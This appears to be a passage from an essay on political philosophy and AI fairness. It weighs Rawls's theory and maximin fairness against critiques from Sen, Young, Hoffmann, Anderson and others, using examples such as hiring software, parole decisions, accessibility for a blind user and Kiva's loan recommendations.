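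An attempt to close a gap can hurt some of the people it is meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe earlier work that used real data on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. Software had to select men and women at equal rates without using their gender directly, so it relied on clues such as the applicant's subfield. It favoured people in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. Women who wanted to study machine learning were therefore marked down too, although the programme had the fewest women in that subfield.

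Maximin fairness avoids some of these problems. It selects the best available model without needing a description of a perfect one, so Sen's objection has little force against it. It would also probably rule out the judge who refuses everyone, since a judge who considered the cases would make fewer mistakes for every group. But its formula includes only groups and their losses, not what caused the losses or who should correct them, so it can't distinguish the two firms' problems either.

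Fazelpour and Lipton also discuss the proofs that no model can satisfy every fairness metric at once. They point out that a firm controls only its own predictions, not the history that produced its data, so the proofs show only that one decision-maker cannot end every disparity alone, not that fairness is impossible, as some people conclude. They recommend starting from an actual complaint, finding its causes and treating any ideal as a hypothesis about how to solve the problem. If the solution fails, the ideal is open to revision too. Simmons gives ideals a larger role, because he thinks they set the goal to work toward.

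Fazelpour and Lipton think fairness formulas are popular because companies can use them to claim to be fair and carry on as before. They cite the hiring company Pymetrics, which described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of a single metric. Estrada extends Mills's criticism to AI ethics as a whole. He argues that researchers from different disciplines can easily agree that fairness is a virtue, and that they have little incentive to ask harder questions about power and profit because much of their funding comes from the industry they study. This is plausible, but Estrada offers no measurements to support it, and he acknowledges that some influential books in the field focus on actual harms.

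### Who bears the shortfall?

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi's *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) accepts Fazelpour and Lipton's point that real systems operate under non-ideal conditions, but still uses ideals. In its account of "approximate justice", a developer first decides how benefits should ideally be distributed among individuals. No real system will achieve that distribution exactly, so the developer then checks whether the departures from it fall more heavily on some groups.

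Hertweck and colleagues give an example with six workers, three from group A and three from a marginalised group B. The groups are similar in talent and motivation. In the first case, the hourly wages are €10 (A), €20 (B), €30 (A), €40 (B), €50 (A) and €60 (B). In the second, the workers from B earn €10, €20 and €30, while those from A earn €40, €50 and €60. Maximin ranks the cases equally because the lowest wage is €10 in both. Hertweck and colleagues prefer the first case and suggest an additional test, such as whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5%.

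Rawls has a reason to prefer the mixed case too. If unequal opportunities explain why everyone in B earns less, fair equality of opportunity rules out that arrangement before the difference principle applies. Hertweck and colleagues read him this way, so their example is an objection to using maximin alone, not to Rawls's full theory. But their test can't distinguish between the two hiring firms, because it shows which group loses but not why. They say that practitioners should not treat a good score as proof of justice.

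### Silva on power and the worst-off

Silva thinks we shouldn't look to Rawls for help with racist or sexist AI, because Rawls has no account of structural power, the power that some social groups have over others through habits and unwritten rules as well as laws. Silva adapts an exercise by the American teacher Jane Elliott, who told her pupils that blue-eyed people were better than brown-eyed people. He imagines that the teacher also puts the brown-eyed children in a back corner. No rule forbids Suzy, a clever brown-eyed girl, to speak, but after some weeks the teacher is so used to not looking at that corner that she no longer notices when Suzy raises her hand.

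According to Silva, Rawls would call this classroom unjust only because it fails to meet his two principles, not because of the prejudice. Silva seems to separate these reasons too sharply, since treating children as inferior because of their eye colour is one way of failing to meet those principles. Silva also draws on Simmons to argue that Rawls would permit a society to leave a prejudice alone, or even introduce a new one, if this was a necessary step towards full justice. This is troubling, but Rawls also requires each step to be morally permissible, politically feasible and likely to succeed. Simmons admits that Rawls is vague about these conditions, so it is unclear how much they would rule out.

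Silva is right that Rawls doesn't explain how a habit like the teacher's arises or how anyone would detect it. For an explanation, Silva turns to the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argues that people often act out prejudice without being aware of it, and that its victims can expose it by comparing their experiences. Women in the United States did this in the 1970s, when they began to use the term "sexual harassment" for behavior that others had dismissed as flirting. Silva proposes that black and Hispanic communities could similarly discuss parole decisions about their members, notice a pattern of refusals and report it to the software's developers.

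Such meetings could reveal problems that a developer never thought to measure. But they would not show how often the software refuses similar applicants from other groups, so someone would still need to compare the records. Silva accepts that the meetings would complement technical methods. Young's account of power can also complement Rawls's theory. Her account helps to explain how a parole system came to disadvantage a group, while his theory offers reasons for judging that unjust and for deciding which injustices are most urgent.

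Silva also claims that the difference principle concerns only income groups, so researchers working on maximin fairness are wrong to apply it to groups defined by race or gender. Rawls's text is less restrictive. In section 16 of *A Theory of Justice*, he says people normally have two relevant social positions, their equal citizenship and their place in the distribution of income and wealth. But he adds that if a society bases unequal basic rights on fixed characteristics such as sex or race, those characteristics also define relevant positions. If men had greater rights than women, for example, the inequality would have to benefit women and be acceptable from their point of view. Rawls thought such inequalities would seldom, if ever, pass this test, so a just society would not ordinarily need the extra positions.

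Silva's claim is therefore roughly right for a just society but wrong as a general rule, because there is an exception for unjust societies. The exception is narrow, since Rawls was writing about unequal rights rather than unequal error rates. A developer could cite section 16 when software helps to deny a racial minority its basic liberties, for instance through wrongful detention. The passage gives much less support for treating women as the worst-off group merely because a film recommender predicts their tastes less accurately.

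## Is justice in AI mainly about who gets what?

Rawls compares people's shares of primary goods, and a developer who applies maximin fairness compares groups' error rates. Both measure what each person or group has and judge how it is distributed. Some critics think shares of goods are the wrong thing to measure. Others think measuring shares of any kind misses injustices such as contempt, domination and having no say.

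### What people can do with their share

Sen criticised Rawls's choice of measure thirty years before *The Idea of Justice*, in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?" He argued that a disabled person may need much more money than others to do the same things. The difference principle ignores this because it ranks people by the primary goods they hold. Rawls had worried that hard cases like this distract us by arousing pity. Sen replied that leaving them out is also a mistake, and that the problem goes well beyond hard cases, since people's needs vary with their health, work, climate and even body size.

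Suppose a city buys 200 units of access to an AI service and gives 100 each to two residents, Ana and Tom. Ana turns 90% of her access into useful results. Tom is blind, and the service works so badly with his screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) that he manages only 40%.

| Arrangement | Access, Ana and Tom | Useful results, Ana and Tom | Total results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | 100 and 100 | 90 and 40 | 130 |
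| Equal results | 62 and 138 | About 55 each | About 111 |
| Equal access, and a repair that doubles Tom's rate to 80% | 100 and 100 | 90 and 80 | 170 |

The first arrangement gives both residents equal access, so by that measure neither is worse off and the difference principle gives no reason to change it. Equalising the results means giving Tom more than twice as much access as Ana, which lowers the total. The repair does better in both respects, though the table doesn't include its cost.

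Sen's alternative measure is capability, which here means what Tom could get done with the service, whether or not he chooses to use it. Sen did not want to measure happiness, because a disabled person may be as happy as anyone else and still be unable to get around town.

Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, argues that fairness metrics have the same weakness. If the developer of hiring software tried to make up for past discrimination by sending more online tests to disabled applicants, a count of the tests would look fair, but a blind applicant would gain nothing from tests that don't work with a screen reader.

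Lundgard's other example is a real attempt to apply the difference principle. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues used it to improve a text-prediction model for speakers of African-American English, since such models tend to work badly for them. Some of these speakers might be glad if their phones stopped marking their words as mistakes. Others might feel stereotyped, or dislike a company imitating a way of speaking that they value partly because it is their own. The evaluation could not show how these speakers would react, because the researchers asked anonymous online workers to respond as if they spoke the dialect and did not record which workers actually spoke it.

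Lundgard's abstract suggests that nobody can build Rawls's theory into machine learning without also building in its bias against disabled people, but the body of the paper concludes only that researchers have misapplied the theory. They used the difference principle without the rest of the theory, as maximin fairness does, and applied it to a messaging app. The two examples support this narrower conclusion.

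### Rawls's reply, and the problem of measurement

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) answers Sen by saying that the primary goods on Rawls's list already depend on what citizens can do. Citizens need these goods to develop and use two basic abilities, a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Lowry (2018) reads the whole theory similarly, saying that Rawls first secures equal basic liberties and that the rest of his two principles make those liberties worth having.

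Rawls also thinks his measure is flexible enough to handle illness and accidents. It is based on what people can expect over a whole life, including public services. Two citizens with the same health cover therefore have the same expectations, even if one falls ill and receives far more treatment. Legislators would set the level of cover once they knew how common different illnesses were and what else society had to pay for. They could also treat accessible software as something every citizen can expect. That would favour repairing the service over giving Tom extra units.

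This reply covers people who temporarily fall below the minimum needed for full participation in society. Rawls sets aside the most severe disabilities. He accepts that we have duties to everyone, but says he does not know how far his theory extends to these cases. He adds that Sen's approach might have to supplement it. Sen's objection therefore still holds for people with severe lifelong disabilities.

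The two sides are closer than the debate suggests. According to *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, Sen believes that the best place for capabilities is within Rawls's primary goods. (He disagrees with Rawls about much else, and Sen later called the dispute over measures a rather limited part of their differences.)

Thomas Pogge defends Rawls's measure by arguing that citizens have to be able to check it. In Lundgard's account of the debate, Pogge argues that the difference principle needs a complete ranking that shows who is worse off and by how much. Income provides such a ranking, but capabilities are of many kinds. If one applicant can complete the hiring test but not challenge the result, and another can do the reverse, it isn't obvious who is worse off. Measuring capabilities can also be intrusive. Before giving Tom 138 units, the city would have to find out about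 his eyesight and how he uses a computer.

Martha Nussbaum, another leading capability theorist, replies that Rawls gets his clear ranking only by limiting it to income and wealth. Lundgard also proposes a way to make capabilities public. Developers and the people affected would agree on which capabilities matter, choose indicators for each, bring everyone up to a baseline and then raise the baseline. If blind applicants took part, they would probably report the faulty test at once. Lundgard's suggestion to average the indicators is less convincing, because an applicant who scored 1 on four of them and 0 on being able to submit the test would still average 0.8.

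Pogge's objection is strongest against schemes that adjust each person's share. It is weaker against repairing the service, because the city can check whether software works with a screen reader without learning anything about Tom.

### Hoffmann and the background to distribution

Tom's difficulty began when a designer assumed that users could see. Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, gives a similar example, a building without wheelchair access, which excludes many otherwise capable people by treating one way of moving around as normal. Hoffmann criticises the ideas behind US antidiscrimination law, the research on biased data that follows them, and liberal political frameworks in general. The paper does not argue against Rawls by name.

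Hoffmann describes three limits of this way of thinking. The first is its focus on bad actors. In 1978 the legal scholar Alan Freeman argued that US courts treated discrimination as the misconduct of particular individuals, so victims had to show who was to blame and exactly what harm that person had caused. Hoffmann thinks researchers who look for bad data or a bad algorithm make a similar mistake. They may find and correct the fault, but they treat the social conditions that produced the data as outside their responsibility.

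Hoffmann also criticises "single-axis thinking", which considers race and gender one at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men or with white women. Maximin fairness can have the same problem. Suppose a model serves equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and is wrong for 20% of the Black women and 4% of everyone else. The error rate is 12% for women and 12% for Black people, so a developer who checks race and gender separately will miss the 20% error rate for Black women.

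Checking combined groups would reveal it, but Hoffmann doesn't think that is enough. Researchers would still take the categories as given and look only at who does badly, rather than at how institutions create these categories and who benefits from them.

The most important limit for Rawls is the focus on a narrow set of goods, namely rights, opportunities and resources. Hoffmann cites Safiya Noble's finding that Google once returned degrading results for the search "black girls". Compensation does much less to repair an attack on someone's dignity than to replace lost money. Hoffmann adds that data systems help shape the norms and meanings people use to judge whether a distribution is fair. Hiring software, for example, might score applicants highly for never having taken a break from work. Even if a developer adjusted the scores so that men and women were hired at equal rates, employers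 would still think of a good worker as someone who has never stopped work to care for a child.

This seems right about what a metric can miss. Hoffmann's historical argument is weaker. Hoffmann argues that decades of attention to rights, opportunities and resources have not worked for the most marginalised groups, citing mass incarceration and the racial wealth gap in the United States. But these failures might also have happened because governments never distributed those goods fairly. Hoffmann accepts that such goods can be part of a solution, and objects to treating them as the whole of it.

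The argument goes back to Iris Marion Young's *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). Young thought theories of distribution take too much for granted, including who makes decisions, how a society divides its work and whose way of life counts as normal. In one of her examples, residents of a Massachusetts town opposed a decision to put a hazardous waste plant there. They complained that state law gave them no power to refuse it, which is a different complaint from bearing more than their share of the risk. Young also objected to treating power or self-respect as something people have in larger or smaller amounts, because both depend on how people treat one another.

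Young named Rawls as a target, but her first point only partly applies to him. The basic structure consists of the institutions that produce a distribution, and Rawls's first principle covers political rights as well as personal freedoms. Young later agreed, in a 2006 essay that Hoffmann cites, that the basic structure is the right subject for a theory of justice, but she objected that philosophers still looked mostly at the distributions it produces.

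Hoffmann's earlier work is similarly sympathetic to Rawls. In *Beyond distributions and primary goods*, Hoffmann (2017) reviewed more than 150 articles on information and technology that used Rawls's ideas, and found that the most significant applications dealt mainly with unequal shares of information. Hoffmann recommends two other parts of Rawls's theory, the basic structure and the importance of self-respect.

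Hoffmann (2014), in *Google Books as Infrastructure of In/justice*, had already tried this approach on Google's project to scan the world's books. Earlier Rawlsian work had focused mainly on who had access to information. Hoffmann also considered the quality of the scans and catalogue data, whether readers could see a book's index in the preview, and what Google thought made information valuable. These choices affect which books and subjects readers can find, even if everyone has the same access to the site.

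### Standing as equals

Elizabeth Anderson's "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) is the best-known statement of relational egalitarianism, the view that equality is fundamentally about how people relate to one another. Anderson mainly criticised luck egalitarianism, which holds that justice should cancel the effects of bad luck but leave people to bear the consequences of their own choices. She argued that this view is harsh to people who choose badly, since it gives a reckless driver no claim to medical help after a crash, and insulting to the people it does help. To illustrate the insult, she imagined a government office sending cheques with letters explaining that the recipients were too untalented or too ugly to do well without the money.

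Anderson thought egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a society in which people live as equals. Goods still matter for this purpose, because a person who cannot afford food or travel can hardly take part in public life. She drew on Sen's idea of capability and held that society owes everyone effective access to whatever they need to avoid oppression and function as equal citizens.

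Ben Green applies this kind of thinking to algorithms in "Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness" (2022), drawing on Anderson and two legal scholars, Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin. The title refers to the proofs that no model can satisfy every fairness metric at once. Green thinks this conflict looks inescapable because researchers consider one decision at a time. He recommends reducing both the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm that an unfavorable decision causes.

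Suppose a court's software wrongly labels 30% of one group of harmless defendants as high risk, and 20% of another. If judges jail everyone with that label, the difference is a grave injustice. But if the court instead sends these defendants a reminder of their hearing and pays their bus fare, a mistaken label does little damage. The metrics still conflict mathematically, but the consequences are much less serious. Green's advice is harder to follow for a developer who can change the score but not what the court does with it.

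*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) discusses chatbots and image generators, which often don't decide who gets a loan or a job. The descriptions and pictures of people that these systems produce can still affect a group's standing. Engelmann and Susser argue that accuracy, which researchers often try to improve, is the wrong standard for these portrayals. In their example, image searches returned mostly men for "doctor" and mostly women for "nurse". The results roughly matched the American workforce at the time, but they may also have reinforced the idea that medicine is for men. It is also unclear who has the authority to decide whether a picture of a culture is accurate when its members disagree.

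They propose a standard from the political theorist Nancy Fraser, who holds that justice requires arrangements that let all adults "interact with one another as peers". This takes both enough material resources and social norms that do not treat some kinds of people as inferior. Fraser's example is a Black banker on Wall Street who cannot get a taxi to stop for him. His income is already high, so more money would not solve the problem.

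Engelmann and Susser make a good case that a portrayal can be accurate and still harmful. But their standard is hard to apply, because they offer no way to measure whether a set of images lowers anybody's standing and, following Fraser, they think no algorithm could calculate it. They want the public to decide such questions through debate. In the meantime, companies have to choose what their image generators produce when someone asks for a picture of a doctor.

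### What Kiva's staff worried about

Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, asked people who work with Kiva's recommendation system what they thought fairness involved. Kiva is an American non-profit whose website lets people lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world. In three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, nine employees from five departments considered which loans Kiva should show to a new lender and which it should recommend by email to an existing one. They then discussed how they would know whether the results were fair.

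The researchers sorted the answers into three kinds of concern.

| Kind of justice | What it covers | A dilemma that staff raised |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | How people are treated and portrayed | Photographs make borrowers seem human, but lenders may favour those with a clear, smiling picture |
| Procedural | How decisions are made | Kiva could promote neglected loans, which one employee compared to "playing God", or leave lenders to choose |
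| Distributive | Who ends up with what | Staff weren't sure whether unequal funding speeds would be a sign of unfairness |

Some of these concerns are about distribution. A smiling photograph matters partly because it may attract money that would otherwise go to another borrower. One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as farmers' markets do with stalls, which would distribute visibility. The wish to portray borrowers with dignity is different, because a demeaning photograph would be objectionable even if it brought in more money.

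Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues asked each group to choose three indicators of fairness. The most popular were how many lenders lent again and how often loans that were about to expire or nearly funded got their money, both of which measure outcomes. So the staff cared about more than distribution but struggled to say how they would measure the rest.

The study is small, and one of its authors works for Kiva. No borrowers or lenders took part, so employees spoke for the people whose dignity and choices were under discussion. The study is good evidence of what one organisation's staff worry about, but less so of what borrowers would consider unfair.

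### Is Rawls a relational egalitarian?

Rawls's defenders can reply that he was concerned with people's standing all along. Equal basic liberties come first in his theory, and his list of primary goods includes the social bases of self-respect. Gabriel relies on these bases when he argues that cash cannot make up for every harm an AI system does. Rawls thought that citizens' self-respect is supported mainly by having publicly recognised equal rights, and he did not try to distribute self-respect itself. This answers part of Young's complaint that he treats self-respect as a thing people own.

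The best evidence is Rawls's comparison of two economic systems. Under welfare-state capitalism, a few people own most of the wealth and the government supports those who fall behind. Rawls rejects this system even if the support is generous, partly because it may leave a discouraged class of people who take no part in public life. He prefers a "property-owning democracy", which spreads capital and education widely from the start. In such a society, he writes, the least advantaged are equal citizens who do their share and are owed fair terms in return, not "objects of our charity and compassion, much less our pity". Anderson's complaint about insulting cheques is very similar.

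Anderson still thinks the difference principle might demand large sacrifices from people slightly above the bottom for trivial gains to those below them, and she is less troubled than Rawls by unequal incomes once everyone has enough to function as an equal. Rawls's idea of fair terms between people who all contribute also fits badly with people who are too disabled to work. Young and Fraser explain how everyday habits or images lower a group's status, which Rawls says little about. But he is clearly a relational egalitarian in part, and his principles about goods serve the aim of letting people relate as equals.

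Maximin fairness has no comparable aim. If two chatbots each give wrong answers to 8% of questions from every group, but one also talks down to people who write in a regional dialect, the formula ranks them equally because it compares only error rates.

If a developer counted each condescending reply as an extra error, enough extra accuracy could still make up for any insult. A third chatbot might give dialect speakers only 4% wrong answers and be condescending in another 3% of its replies. Its score for them would be 7%, better than the 8% of a chatbot that was never condescending. If dialect speakers were the worst-served group, the formula would rank the condescending chatbot higher. Rawls, by contrast, protects equal standing chiefly through equal basic liberties, which no economic gain can outweigh.
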